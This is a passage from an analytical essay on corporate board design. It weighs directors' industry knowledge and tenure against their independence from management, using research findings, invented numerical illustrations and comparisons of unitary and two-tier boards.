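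But the experts, though suspicious, didn't know what had been left out. One of them, who ran information technology at another organisation, asked for an independent review of the company's security. When the other directors asked what the problem was, the director replied, "I don't know what to be worried about if I don't know." The company's head of security later said that the review wouldn't have happened without this director, and that it forced the team to measure how good its defences were. The director had enough experience to see that the board needed a review, but still needed the review to establish the facts.

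The same is true of the drug company. Suppose that 20 out of every 100 similar trials have a serious problem with enrolment. Management's reports look clean for 12 of those 20, and for 72 of the 80 sound trials. An experienced director who knows these figures will see that a clean report still leaves a 12 in 84 chance of a serious problem, or one in seven, while a generalist might take the report as proof that all is well. The experienced director also knows to ask for each hospital's enrolment records, but until she sees them, she can't tell whether this trial has a serious problem.

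### What else comes with industry experience

A director who has spent 25 years in an industry may share its blind spots. If every company in it tests its products too little, she will think this company's testing is normal. An outsider to the industry might ask a naive but useful question. However, Adams, Akyol and Verwijmeren, in *Director Skill Sets*, found that firms perform better when their directors' skills have more in common, perhaps because such directors understand one another more easily. That result is about firm performance, and directors who work together smoothly can still all miss the same danger.

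Industry veterans may also want more work in the industry. A retired executive who hopes for a consulting contract or another board seat has a reason not to become known as difficult. The NYSE's automatic tests cover a director's present and recent ties, but not a job she hopes to get next year.

Directors from suppliers and customers have a more direct conflict. They might favour their own employer when the board discusses prices or contracts, and Dass and colleagues add that they may leak valuable information to the firm's rivals. Under the NYSE's rules, only large dealings between the two companies automatically disqualify such a director from being independent. A supplier with revenue of $5 billion could sell the company $100 million of parts a year, exactly 2% of that revenue, and its employee could still qualify as an independent director if the company's board decided that the relationship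 was not material.

Ties to similar firms can also help. Gaspar, Wang and Xu (2026) studied directors who also sit on the boards of other companies in the same industry, which is common in the United States despite the antitrust rule. Firms with such directors wasted less on excessive investment, and evidence from board changes with outside causes suggests that the directors produced this effect. These directors bring current information about what similar companies are doing, but they could also pass the firm's own information to those companies.

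A director's experience in only part of a firm's business can reduce the firm's value. The finance magazine CFO describes research in which conglomerates (groups of unrelated businesses) invested less efficiently and had lower values when their outside directors had related industry experience. One possible reason is that a director who knows one division well argues for giving it too much money.

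### Former employees

Unlike a veteran of another company, a former employee knows this firm, including which factory manager hides bad news and whom to call for an honest answer. Under the NYSE rules, she can count as independent three years after she leaves, if she has no other disqualifying tie. If she joins the board the day after she leaves, her label can change from "outside" to "independent" three years later, even though she still has the same friends.

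Bowen and Taillard (2025), in *Revisiting board independence mandates*, used this rule to measure the value of such directors. When the stock exchanges began to require a majority of independent directors, some firms could comply by reclassifying existing directors, including former employees who had left long enough ago, while others had to replace directors. Eligibility depended mostly on events before the rule, so firms had little opportunity to arrange it.

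The firms that had to replace directors lost 2.7 percentage points of return on assets relative to those that could reclassify them, or $270 million of profit a year for a company with $10 billion of assets. Their overheads rose and their workers became less productive. The two groups' profits had moved in parallel before the rule, which makes the comparison more convincing. Bowen and Taillard conclude that former employees in particular help firms to run well because they understand the operations.

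This is probably the best evidence that firm-specific knowledge on the board has value, but the effect is very large for a change of a few part-time directors. Part of the loss may have come from the disruption of replacing several people at once, regardless of what they knew. The study also measures profit, so it doesn't show whether former employees would restrain a dangerous project. They might be worse at this than anyone else if they had started the project. Their knowledge of the firm also goes out of date as its staff and projects change.

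### Three candidates for one seat

Suppose the drug company has one board seat to fill. One hospital in its main trial has been enrolling the wrong patients, but management has told the board only that enrolment is on schedule. A new director will get the problem corrected only if she suspects it, obtains the facts and presses the matter against management's wishes. The chances below are invented, and each is her chance of completing a step once she has completed the earlier ones.

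| Candidate | Suspects a problem | Gets the facts | Presses the matter | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's head of research | 90% | 100% | 20% | 18% |
| Former head of research at a rival | 50% | 60% | 80% | 24% |
| Retired airline chief executive | 15% | 60% | 90% | 8% |

The company's own head of research almost certainly knows about the hospital, but she reports to the chief executive and may be responsible for the mistake. The rival's former head of research knows that a healthy total can hide one bad hospital, so she may ask for separate figures, but management can delay them or tidy them up. The retired airline chief executive is the most willing to confront management, but he probably won't notice the problem.

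The ranking changes easily. If the company's head of research were 40% likely to speak up, perhaps because the outside directors will choose the next chief executive, her overall chance would double to 36%. The rival's former executive would also reach 36% if the board could send its own auditor to the hospitals, which would raise her chance of getting the facts from 60% to 90%. The same power would raise the airline executive's chance only to 12%, because he would rarely think to use it.

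## Does long board service add more knowledge than it costs in independence?

A firm can also build its outside directors' knowledge by keeping them longer. The retired airline chief executive would probably miss the bad hospital in the drug company's trial during his first year on the board. After ten years of board papers and laboratory visits, he might well notice it, but he would also have spent those years working with the people he has to challenge.

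The best-known study finds that share value is highest when a board's outside directors have served for about ten years on average, but this doesn't imply that each director should leave after ten years. The one direct test of a legal limit on tenure, in South Korea, found that directors voted against management slightly more often, but it didn't measure whether they oversaw risk better.

### Learning the firm and growing close to its managers

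Vafeas (2003), in *Length of Board Tenure and Outside Director Independence*, set out two competing hypotheses about long service. It may be a sign of commitment, experience and competence, or it may mark directors who have befriended management at shareholders' expense, though both can be true of the same person.

Many outside directors start with a lot to learn. *On Long-Tenured Independent Directors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) quotes William George, a Harvard Business School professor who served as an independent director on nine boards and had industry-specific knowledge on none of them. The article argues that directors who stay learn how the firm responded to earlier shocks, and that this knowledge helps the firm through later ones. For example, a director who was on a drug company's board during its last failed trial knows which early reassurances turned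 out to be wrong.

The longer a director serves, the better she knows the managers and the more of their decisions she has approved. By her eighth year, questioning a project may mean admitting that she was wrong to vote for it in her third.

A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows how the two processes could combine. Suppose a director's knowledge of the firm after t years is 1 − e^(−at), so that she learns quickly at first and then more slowly. Her independence starts at 1 and fades as e^(−bt). She has to notice a problem and also be willing to press it, so her value as a monitor is the product of the two:

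(1 − e^(−at)) × e^(−bt)

Another year helps until the loss of independence outweighs the gain in knowledge, which happens at:

t = ln((a + b)/b) / a

If a = 0.2 and b = 0.03, she is at her best after about 10 years.

| Years served | Knowledge | Independence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

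The peak is fairly flat, with any length of service from 8 to 13 years coming within about 2% of the best result. Her first few years are much worse than her last few. If the firm is harder to understand and she learns half as fast, the peak moves to nearly 15 years. If her independence fades twice as fast, perhaps because the chief executive is very persuasive, the peak comes at about seven years.

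In the illustration, every loss of independence is harmful, but in the friendly-board model a less independent board may learn more because the chief executive confides in it.

### The ten-year peak

Huang and Hilary (2018), in *Zombie board*, looked for this pattern at companies in the S&P 1500 between 1998 and 2010. On average, a board's outside directors had served for 8.2 years. Comparing each firm with itself over time, and allowing for other characteristics of the firm, its board and its chief executive, they estimated that average service of T years changes Tobin's Q by:

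0.028T − 0.0014T²

Q is highest when average service is 10 years, and in other versions of the test the peak is between 8 and 11 years. The effect is modest. Q rises from about 1.70 to 1.72 as average service goes from five years to seven, and it falls by about half as much between 11 years and 13. Return on assets follows a similar curve.

A curve of this form has to be symmetrical, so Huang and Hilary also compared groups of boards directly. Q was 0.036 lower where average service was 8 years or less than where it was between 8 and 11 years, but the evidence for this gap was weak. Q was 0.081 lower where average service was 11 years or more than in the same middle group, and the evidence for this gap was strong.

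Individual directors may follow a similar path. *Outside Director Tenure Length* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2023) describes a survey in which Veltrop and colleagues asked directors of 30 Dutch housing corporations to rate one another's involvement. Involvement rose with years of service and then fell. Among directors who identified strongly with the organisation, the early shortfall in involvement was smaller, but the later decline was steeper.

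Long service could look harmful because struggling firms can't recruit new directors and so keep their old ones. To address this, Huang and Hilary studied 151 outside directors who died suddenly. Over three days, the firm's shares beat the market by about 1% when a death moved the board's average tenure towards ten years, and trailed it by about 1.4% when a death moved the average away from ten years. Poor results are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But a death removes a particular person as well as some years of service, and a director who dies while on a very long-serving board may have been closer to management than one on a newer board.

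Inexperience did the most harm at firms that were hard to understand from outside. At firms with few analysts for their size, Q was 0.141 lower if average service was eight years or less. At firms with many analysts, the gap was only 0.020, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The pattern was the same when analysts' forecast errors or disagreement were used to identify hard-to-understand firms. But overlong service did about as much harm at both kinds of firm. Huang and Hilary did not estimate a separate peak for hard-to-understand firms, but their result fits the illustration, in which slower learning makes longer service worthwhile.

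It also suggests another explanation for Duchin and colleagues' finding that independent directors did badly where information about the firm was hard to get. The directors whom firms added between 2000 and 2005 had served at most five years when the study ended. Some of the apparent damage may have occurred because they were new, in which case it would have faded as they learned. But both studies have the weaknesses of measures based on analysts' forecasts.

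The harm from long board service depended more on the chief executive. At founder-run firms, Q was 0.205 lower where directors' average service was 11 years or more, compared with 0.094 lower at other firms. The drop was also more than twice as large under long-serving chief executives as under newer ones.

### One veteran or a whole board of them

Vafeas and later researchers reached opposite conclusions about directors who serve for a very long time. Vafeas studied outside directors of large American firms in 1994 and found that those with 20 or more years' service were almost twice as likely as others to work in a profession affiliated with management. As Kim and colleagues report, pay committees with these directors also paid the chief executive more, especially where the chief executive was powerful.

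But these directors may have been close to management when they joined, rather than growing friendly with it over time. Livnat, Smith and colleagues note in *Do Directors Have a Use-By Date?* (2019) that many were bankers, consultants or lawyers with ties to the firm, and that the longest-serving directors were more likely to have been affiliated with managers from the start. A rule about business ties would have kept them from ever counting as independent, while a rule about length of service would remove them only after years on the board.

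Long service looks much better when researchers count only independent directors. *Should Independent Directors Have Term Limits?* (Dou, Sahgal and Zhang, 2015) examines those who had served for 15 years or more (the threshold reported in UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of holding on to your board members*). These directors attended more meetings and sat on more committees than other independent directors. Firms with more of them paid their chief executives less and were more likely to dismiss them for poor results. These firms also made fewer but better acquisitions and were less likely to deliberately misreport their earnings. Dou and colleagues conclude that term limits may be misguided. However, firms may have kept their best directors, who could have been good monitors from the beginning.

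Bonini, Deng and colleagues found in *Long-Tenured Independent Directors and Firm Performance* (2022) that share prices fell when a very long-serving independent director died. This seems to conflict with Huang and Hilary's result, but one such director among several newcomers can raise a board's average tenure towards ten years. The same director on a board of veterans may add little that the others don't already know.

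Other evidence also favours a mixture of new and long-serving directors. Huang and Hilary found that long average tenure lowered Tobin's Q less where directors' lengths of service varied more. According to Kim and colleagues, Li and Wahid found that companies whose audit committees mixed newer and longer-serving members were less likely to have to correct their accounts. In a mixed group, newcomers can learn from veterans what happened before and ask why the firm still does things the same way.

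Nili's *The "New Insiders"* (2016) describes the long-serving director as a hybrid who meets the formal tests of independence but has many of the traits that executives used to bring to the board. The comparison is good up to a point. Unlike an executive, a new insider doesn't report to the chief executive and can't expect a promotion for agreeing with her. But even after 20 years of reading management's board papers, he may not know something that every engineer in the laboratory knows.

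A long-serving director's independence depends partly on who is running the firm. Bonini and colleagues found that long-serving directors added more value if the firm had gone through several chief executives during their time on the board, and added none where management was entrenched. A director who has served for 15 years under one chief executive is in a different position from one who has served as long but whose chief executive arrived last year. The second director may know the firm better than the new chief executive does and owe her nothing. The years a director has spent with the current chief executive are probably a better guide to independence than total years on the board.

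Findings on outcomes more closely related to risk are also mixed. In studies reviewed by Livnat and colleagues, Beasley linked longer service by outside directors to less fraud, and Muller-Kahle and co-authors found that financial firms specialising in subprime lending had shorter-serving directors than firms that stayed out of it. Bonini and colleagues found that firms with a very long-serving independent director faced fewer class-action lawsuits. But Berberich and co-authors linked longer service to more bankruptcies, major lawsuits and scandals.

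Huang and Hilary's work on accounting restatements may partly explain the disagreement. Firms were least likely to have to correct their accounts when their directors had served about ten years on average, and more likely when average service was shorter or longer. A researcher who fits a straight line to such data could find that longer service helps or harms, depending on how long the directors in the sample had served. Most of this evidence is correlational, and it mainly concerns losses to investors rather than to other people.

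### When knowledge goes out of date

A director's knowledge can lose its value if the firm changes. Livnat and colleagues studied up to 3,800 American firms between 1996 and 2016. They counted any director the firm didn't employ as independent. The market-to-book ratio peaked when directors had served eight or nine years on average, then declined, more sharply at fast-growing firms. Livnat and colleagues suggest that a board's mix of skills and contacts suits the firm as it was when the directors joined, and becomes less useful as the business changes.

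Livnat and Suslava (2021), in *Board Tenure and Firm Performance*, also found that investors would have earned an extra 0.49% to 0.70% a month by buying shares in firms whose directors averaged more than 12 years' service and betting against firms averaging less than two. This result is harder to reconcile with a decline. They interpret long service as a sign of stability, since shareholders who are happy with a company have little reason to change its board. If so, some of the benefit that other studies credit to experienced directors may come from the firm already having been in good shape.

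The earlier illustration can include knowledge that goes out of date. Suppose a director still learns at rate a, but what she knows becomes obsolete at rate d. However long she serves, her knowledge can't rise above a/(a + d), and her value as a monitor peaks at:

t = ln((a + b + d)/b) / (a + d)

If a and d are both 0.2 and b is still 0.03, she never knows more than half of what matters, and she is at her best after about seven years instead of ten. If d is 0.5, her knowledge levels off at 29% and she peaks before the end of her fifth year.

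Directors therefore have a reason to stay longer at a firm that is hard to understand and to leave sooner at one that changes quickly. At a firm that is both, faster learning helps more than longer service. If a and d are both 0.2, doubling the rate at which a director learns raises the ceiling on her knowledge from 50% to 67%, while longer service leaves the ceiling unchanged. She might learn faster by spending more days at the firm or by talking to staff without going through the chief executive.

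The argument for long service assumes that a director keeps learning. But directors who have served together for a long time may stop questioning what they all believe. According to Livnat and colleagues, Coles and co-authors measured this risk by how long directors' service overlapped. They found that longer overlap had no general effect on firm value, but had a negative effect in fast-changing industries and at firms whose boards were small or had few outside connections.

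### Limits on how long directors may serve

Countries disagree about how many years of board service are too many and what should happen when a director exceeds that limit. Kim and colleagues describe several Asian rules as of about 2021, and Brookings' *The trend towards board term limits is based on faulty logic* gives the British and French rules as of 2015.

| Place | Years of service | What happens after that |
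|---|---|---|
| South Korea (from 2020) | 6, or 9 within one business group | The director can't stand for re-election |
| China (2021) | 6 | The director can't stand for re-election |
| Britain (2015) | 9 | The board must explain why it still considers the director independent |
| Hong Kong (2021) | 9 | Shareholders can keep the director by special resolution |
| Singapore (2021) | 9 | Large and small shareholders must each approve in separate votes |
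| India (2021) | 10, in two terms of 5 | The director can return after a break |
| France (2015) | 12 | The director no longer counts as independent |

Singapore and Hong Kong have since replaced these shareholder votes with strict nine-year limits, which Hong Kong is phasing in. ISS-Corporate's *Experience or Independence* also lists limits of six years for South Korea and nine for Britain, and notes that American companies favour longer terms.

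Nili finds that American rules on director independence have mostly ignored length of service, so a director with 30 years on the board can count as independent. Some investors and their advisers apply their own standards. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises shareholders on how to vote, considered more than nine years excessive, according to Huang and Hilary.

The British and French rules change how a firm may describe a director but don't force her to leave. The firm can keep her for her knowledge and find other directors to make up its independent majority. The Korean and Chinese rules require her to leave, so the firm loses her knowledge.

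The ten-year peak is for directors' average tenure, so it is evidence against a nine-year limit, though people sometimes cite it in support of one. If every director leaves after nine years and the firm spaces the departures evenly, its directors will have served about four and a half years on average. On Huang and Hilary's curve, Q would then be about 0.04 lower than at the peak. To keep the average at ten years, directors would have to serve for about 20 years each. Huang points out in *Zombie Boards* that a board whose average is too low can't raise it by replacing directors, because each new one starts at zero.

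In the illustration, too, a director who has passed her peak is still worth more than the novice who would replace her. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.03, her value averages 0.45 a year if she leaves after nine years and 0.54 if she leaves after 20, which is about the best time to leave. A short limit reduces the average less where knowledge goes out of date quickly. With d = 0.2, the best time to leave is after about 14 years, and leaving after nine lowers the average by only about 4%.

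South Korea's six-year limit on outside directors' service provides the most direct evidence. Kim and colleagues say they know of no earlier study of how such a rule affects firm value or directors' votes. When the government introduced the limit in 2020, 629 of the 1,838 listed companies they examined had at least one outside director who had exceeded it. These companies' shares did better than those of similar firms after the government published the final rule. By their estimates, the rule raised share prices by 3.8% at companies with the worst governance rating and lowered them by 3.9% at companies with the best. Only seven companies had the top rating, so the second figure is largely an extrapolation, but it suggests that a uniform limit would hurt some firms.

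Korean companies must also publish how each outside director votes. Before the term limit, long-serving directors voted against management about a third as often as their colleagues. Afterwards, newly elected directors dissented more than the people they replaced, and second-term directors, who could no longer be re-elected, also dissented more. But over the whole period, only 89 of 79,610 votes were dissents. Dissenting votes fell from 27 to 6 in 2020, the first year of the limit, and then rose to 44 in 2021, so the increase depends on a single year.

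More dissent is some evidence of greater independence, but it doesn't show better oversight. A director can vote against a sensible proposal, or persuade management to drop a dangerous one before the vote. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether the companies had fewer frauds or accidents.

Jiang, Wan and Zhao found that directors in China who were in their first term were less likely to dissent than those in their second and last. They attribute this partly to first-term directors wanting management to support their reappointment. If they are right, part of the apparent effect of length of service comes from directors' hope of being reappointed. A single long term with no reappointment might then give directors more freedom to dissent than two short ones, and enough time to learn about the firm, but shareholders would have fewer chances to remove a bad director.

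## Does it help to separate the advisers from the monitors?

Firms that appoint insiders, industry veterans or long-serving outsiders want directors who both know the business and will stand up to its chief executive. A firm can also have one body advise the chief executive and a second body, with different and more independent members, decide whether to overrule her.

In theory, a chief executive will be open with her advisers if a separate body monitors her, however strict that body is. But the monitors then have to find things out for themselves, which is hardest at firms that outsiders struggle to understand. French companies' choices between one board and two fit this theory fairly well. Experiments and studies of performance give little reason to think that two boards generally work better than one, and nearly all of this research concerns shareholder value rather than risk.

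### Two bodies in the friendly-board model

Adams and Ferreira also apply their model to a two-tier board. In the factory example, the chief executive always tells the advisers what she knows, because they can improve her decision but can't take it away from her. She usually has nothing to gain by informing the supervisory board, which can take the decision away and gives her no advice.

The exception is a chief executive who hardly cares about being in charge. An informed supervisory board would build the factory that is best for shareholders, which differs from the size she wants by g and costs her g². If she decides, she relies on imperfect advice and loses σε² on average. She therefore informs the supervisory board only if:

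b < σε² − g²

With g = 0.05, the limit is about 0.013. She would inform a fully independent unitary board until b reached about 4.25.

Above the lower limit, the supervisory board has only the information it can get without her, which it has with probability 1 − c. When it is informed and fully independent, it takes control with probability σε² + g² and saves shareholders the same amount each time, so its monitoring is worth (1 − c)(σε² + g²)² to them. A friendly unitary board always has her information, but its independence is only I′, so its monitoring is worth I′(σε² + g²)². Both structures give her the same advice. Shareholders therefore prefer two tiers if:

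1 − c > I′

With g = 0.05 and b = 10, I′ is about 0.42, so separation is better only if c is below about 0.58. This limit rises to 0.79 at b = 20 and 0.96 at b = 100, because I′ falls as b rises.

This assumes that an uninformed supervisory board leaves the decision to her. At g = 0.05 it does, because taking control would avoid a loss of 0.0025 from the bias but waste advice worth 0.067. A larger bias hurts shareholders more and also makes the advice less informative. At g = 0.18, the loss from the bias is 0.032 and the advice is worth only 0.030, so an uninformed supervisory board would sometimes take control.

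The table compares the structures at b = 10 and g = 0.05.

| Structure | Chance that directors take control | Expected loss to shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly unitary board | 0.78% | 0.0183 |
| Two tiers, c = 0.2 | 1.47% | 0.0182 |
| Two tiers, c = 0.9 | 0.18% | 0.0184 |
| Fully independent unitary board, c = 0.9 | 0.41% | 0.0791 |

Shareholders do almost equally well with two tiers and with a friendly board, because the chief executive gets good advice under both. The choice matters more to anyone who wants someone to be able to stop her. At an opaque firm, where c is 0.9, the supervisory board takes control less than a quarter as often as the friendly board does. It also takes control less often than the fully independent unitary board, whose ignorance costs shareholders so much.

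### If the advisers talk

These results depend on the advisers not telling the supervisory board what they learn. If they always passed this on, confiding in them would be the same as confiding in a fully independent unitary board, which she won't do at b = 10.

Suppose instead that they pass on her information with probability r, and that the supervisory board can't tell whether she has briefed them. She weighs the value of their advice, σM² − σε², against her expected loss from a leak, r(σε² + g²)(b − σε² + g²). She confides in them as long as r is below about 37% when b = 10, or about 4% when b = 100. A leak helps shareholders when it happens, because the supervisory board can then do its job, but the fear of a leak harms them if it stops her from asking for advice.

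In practice, advisers may have good reasons to tell the monitors what they know. In a German company, the chief executive's closest advisers are her colleagues on the management board, and the supervisory board decides whether to reappoint them. As in Raheja's model of succession, an ambitious executive might tell the supervisory board about a bad project to improve his own prospects. That would help the supervisory board monitor the chief executive, but if she expected it, she would be more careful about what she told him.

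### What French companies choose

The condition 1 − c > I′ implies that firms that are hard to understand from outside (a high c) should choose a unitary board, and that firms where the person in charge gains a lot from having control (a high b, and so a low I′) should choose two tiers. French law has let companies choose between the two structures since 1966. As predicted, Belot, Ginglinger and colleagues (2014), in *Freedom of choice between unitary and two-tier boards*, found that firms with severe information asymmetry tended to have unitary boards, while firms that offered more scope for extracting private benefits tended to have two tiers.

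They also found that a chief executive's job depended more on the firm's performance at firms with two-tier boards, which suggests that supervisory boards monitor more closely. This finding concerns how boards discipline executives on behalf of shareholders.

Gelter and Siems (2026), in *Unpacking Board Model Choice in Europe*, report that research-intensive and high-tech firms in the French study tended to have unitary boards, while media and entertainment firms tended to have two-tier boards. Belot and colleagues attributed the first pattern to the informational advantages of a unitary board and the second to private benefits.

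The result for private benefits has a simpler explanation, however. In the model, the chief executive's private benefits take no money from shareholders. But where managers can take value out of the firm, investors might want a supervisory board just for closer supervision, whether or not it affects what the chief executive tells her advisers. The result for opaque firms is better evidence for the model. These firms tended not to have a supervisory board, even though one might expect investors who can't see into a firm to want more supervision.

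Another French result fits the model less well. *Lessons from The French Exception*, an earlier version of the same study, reports that firms were less likely to have two tiers if financial markets and institutions already monitored them well. If outside scrutiny also makes information easier for directors to get, it lowers c, which in the model should make two tiers more attractive. Shareholders probably saw less need for a supervisory board when others were already watching management.

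As Rouyer explains, a company's employees can fill no more than a third of the seats on a French unitary board. A high-tech firm that chooses this structure still has a board made up mostly of outsiders, but they meet together with the executives.

### Habit and other reasons

All of this evidence depends on the assumption that firms think about which structure suits them, and many probably don't. Gelter and Siems collected data on about 147,000 companies in 14 European countries that allow a choice between one and two tiers. All had the legal form of a public company, but most weren't listed on a stock exchange. Only 93 of the 15,055 French companies had two tiers, although the odds of having two were about 40 times higher for listed companies than for otherwise similar unlisted ones.

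In earlier work, Gelter and Siems found that habit was the main reason board structures differ between countries. Even new companies tend to adopt whatever structure the law required before it allowed a choice. About three-quarters of Czech companies have two tiers, which Czech law used to require. In Denmark, which started with a single board, 31 of 35,347 companies have two tiers. Lawyers may also recommend the same structure to all their similar clients.

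Some firms may even choose a supervisory board because it has less influence, although the two-tier structure looks stricter. In several countries, companies large enough that they had to give employees seats on the board were more likely to have two tiers. Gelter and Siems take this as a sign that some companies use the supervisory board to limit the power of employee representatives, who would be closer to management's decisions on a unitary board.

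Separation can also protect managers from a dominant owner. Gelter and Siems cite a theory that a large shareholder who sits only on the supervisory board will interfere less in running the business. That might be good for the firm, but this reason for having two tiers is unrelated to getting the chief executive to speak openly.

Studies of performance don't clearly favour two-tier or unitary boards. Gelter and Siems cite a comparison of German two-tier boards with British unitary ones that found no significant difference in financial performance. A study of several European countries found a higher Tobin's Q at companies with unitary boards, while a third study found that unitary boards were more likely to side with the chief executive and raise her pay. In *Elective Corporate Governance* (2024), Gelter and Siems compared similar firms that had chosen different board structures and found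 few significant differences in revenue, cash or debt. Cash and debt affect how easily a firm can survive a bad year, so the result has some bearing on risk, but only on risk to the firm itself.

### Two boards in the laboratory

Gillette, Noe and Rebello, in *Board structures around the world*, assigned students to different kinds of seven-member board, which avoided the problem of firms choosing their own boards. Before each vote, an insider drew a chip from a bucket to determine whether a project was good or bad. The two outcomes were equally likely, and only the insiders saw the result.

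The incentives were like those in the experiment that Harris and Raviv describe. Insiders each earned at least $2.70 if the board accepted a project, good or bad, and at most $1.80 if the board rejected it. Outsiders earned an average of $2.10 from accepting a good project, $0.30 from accepting a bad one and $1.50 from rejecting either, so without information they were better off rejecting projects. Insiders risked a $0.75 fine if they split or voted against the final decision.

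On the unitary boards, all seven members discussed the project and then voted together. On the two-tier boards, the four insiders voted first. If most of them voted for the project, one of them reported to the three outsiders, who could ask questions and then veto the project. The table gives the results from sessions in which students changed groups after every round.

| Board | Right decision | Bad projects that every insider voted against |
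|---|---|---|
| Unitary, 6 outsiders and 1 insider | at least 93% | 20 of 20 |
| Unitary, 4 outsiders and 3 insiders | at least 93% | 28 of 33 |
| Two tiers, 3 outsiders and 4 insiders | 80% | 19 of 34 |
| Unitary, 3 outsiders and 4 insiders | 62% | 3 of 28 |

The last two boards had the same members, so the rise in right decisions from 62% to 80% came from letting the three outsiders meet separately and veto projects. But a unitary board with a fourth outsider in place of one insider did better still. In theory, this board and the two-tier board should have performed equally well, because the outsiders could block a project on either. Gillette and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of events and the way people communicated. The insiders seem to have been more honest, and the outsiders seem to have trusted them more, when everyone talked in the same room.

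The two-tier boards' distinctive mistake was to reject good projects. They blocked bad ones almost as well as the unitary boards with an outsider majority. Gillette and colleagues conclude that two tiers suit fast-growing firms badly, since those firms have many good projects to lose. That conclusion is about value, and if a bad project could poison a river, it might be reasonable to turn down some good ones to stop it. But the experiment gives no reason to prefer two tiers for safety, because the outsider-majority unitary boards offered about the same protection and rejected fewer good projects.

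The experiment tests only part of the friendly-board model. The outsiders had no expertise to offer, so the insiders couldn't gain by asking for advice. The two-tier boards also had no separate group of advisers. The insiders told the truth more often than the theory predicts. A lone insider should have had no credibility, since he could always call a bad project good, but in these sessions he never voted for a bad project. Gillette and colleagues cite research in which professionals behaved much as students did, but an executive whose career depends on a project has far more reason to mislead a board than a student who stands to gain a dollar or so.

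### What German supervisory boards are told

Redenius-Hövermann, Strenger and Bernhardt explain that German stock corporations must have two boards, and that most German companies with the European legal form, which allows one board or two, have also chosen two. Under section 76 of LawEuro's *Stock Corporation Act* (2021), an English text of the German law, the management board runs the company "on its own responsibility". The supervisory board appoints and dismisses the management board's members and oversees their work.

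Adams and Ferreira's model rules out contracts that force a chief executive to disclose what she knows, but German law tries to do something similar. The law firm Rose & Partner's *Information Rights and Duties of the Management Board and Supervisory Board* quotes the main list of subjects on which management must report:

- planned business policy and other basic questions of planning, including the reasons for any departure from earlier targets;
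- the company's profitability;
- the course of business, especially sales, and the state of the company;
- transactions that could matter a great deal for profitability or for the company's ability to pay its bills.

Management must also report to the supervisory board's chair on other important occasions, and the board can ask for further reports. In the model, enforceable duties like these would lower c and make separation work better.

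The duty to explain missed targets is particularly useful, because management can't just drop a forecast that turned out to be wrong. But managers still write the reports, and at the drug company they could truthfully report that enrolment was on schedule without mentioning the bad hospital. The regular reports also mainly cover planning, profit and sales, so a danger that hasn't yet affected any of these is easy to leave out.

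A common complaint about supervisory boards is that they receive too little information or receive it too late. Gelter and Siems describe the usual argument for unitary boards, that information travels faster when executives and outside directors work together. Wooldridge (2005), in *Dual board system under German company law*, mentions another frequent complaint, that some people sit on too many supervisory boards. A director with several such posts may not have time to follow up a report that looks slightly odd.

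Employee representatives could supply some of the missing facts. Wooldridge describes companies where they hold a third of the supervisory board's seats. Unlike the other members, they work at the firm, so a laboratory technician among them may hear about a faulty test long before it appears in a report to the board. They are inside directors chosen by the workforce rather than by management. They may be less useful if the danger comes from a plant whose closure would put their colleagues out of work. Managers may also tell the whole supervisory board less if they expect to negotiate with some of its members over pay and redundancies.

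### Committees inside a unitary board

American companies separate monitoring in a weaker way, by giving it to committees of outside directors. *Death by Committee?*, by Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin, traces the idea to a 1938 scandal at the drug company McKesson & Robbins, after which the SEC and the NYSE first called for separate audit committees. The published version (Adams et al., 2021) reports that committees made up entirely of outside directors accounted for 25% of all director meetings in 1996 and 45% in 2010.

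Adams and colleagues find evidence that giving these committees formal authority can impair communication and decisions. In a 2016 draft, they attributed this to barriers between inside and independent directors, and reported that average Tobin's Q fell by 4.1% after the reforms of the early 2000s. Much else changed for American companies in those years, so the fall may not be due to committees alone. The finding also concerns shareholder value rather than risk oversight.

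The friendly-board model suggests why committees might work worse than two separate bodies. An audit committee separates the monitors from the firm's insiders but not from its advisers, because the committee's directors also sit on the full board, where they hear what the chief executive says when she asks for advice. They can use what she tells them when they monitor her, so she has as much reason to be guarded as she would if there were no committee. The independent directors also spend less time with the executives who could explain the business to them.

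A committee can still be worth having. An employee may find it easier to report a problem when the chief executive isn't in the room, and a few directors who meet often can examine a subject that the full board would rush through. For someone concerned about risk, the closer monitoring that Faleye and colleagues linked to heavy committee work might be worth some loss of strategic advice, as long as the committee can get information directly from the people who do the work.

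### Advisers without a vote

Many biotechnology companies have a scientific advisory board, which comes closer to the advisory body in the model. It is a panel of outside scientists, separate from the board of directors, who review the company's research and advise management, usually under a confidentiality agreement. They can't vote on the company's decisions or dismiss the chief executive. The scientists in Masulis and Yao's study had a say in both because they sat on the board of directors.

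Management can show such a panel its worst results without risking its control. At the drug company, the head of research might give the scientists each hospital's enrolment figures and ask why one hospital's look strange. If they tell her that the hospital is enrolling the wrong patients, she can stop it before any director hears of the problem.

But suppose she disagrees, because dropping the hospital would delay the drug by a year. The scientists can repeat their advice or resign, but they can't stop the trial, and their confidentiality agreement may prevent them from warning anyone who can. A panel like this is therefore much better at correcting management's mistakes than at restraining managers who understand a danger and want to go ahead anyway. Management also usually chooses and pays the members, sometimes in shares, so they may be reluctant to press an unwelcome point.

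The directors could ask the panel to report to them as well. In the model, this is the same as a leak. Whether management would still be open with the scientists depends on how much it values their advice and how much it fears losing control. A narrower rule might require the scientists to report only serious dangers to patients. Management could then discuss most of its research freely, but it would have a reason to hide the serious dangers from the panel. The rule would work best if the scientists could get the trial data directly from the hospitals.

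## Why did bank reformers after 2008 put experience ahead of independence?

At the end of 2006, outside directors held an average of 82% of board seats at 296 large banks, brokers and insurers in 30 countries, according to *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012). Within two years, several of these firms had collapsed and governments were rescuing others. British reformers concluded that outside directors had known too little about banking, and spent too little time on it, to restrain the executives.

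Banks are a useful test because much of the damage fell on people who didn't own them. Research on the crisis gives some support to the reformers' diagnosis but less to their remedy. It also raises the possibility that some boards understood the risks well enough and took them because shareholders wanted them to.

### What Walker thought had gone wrong

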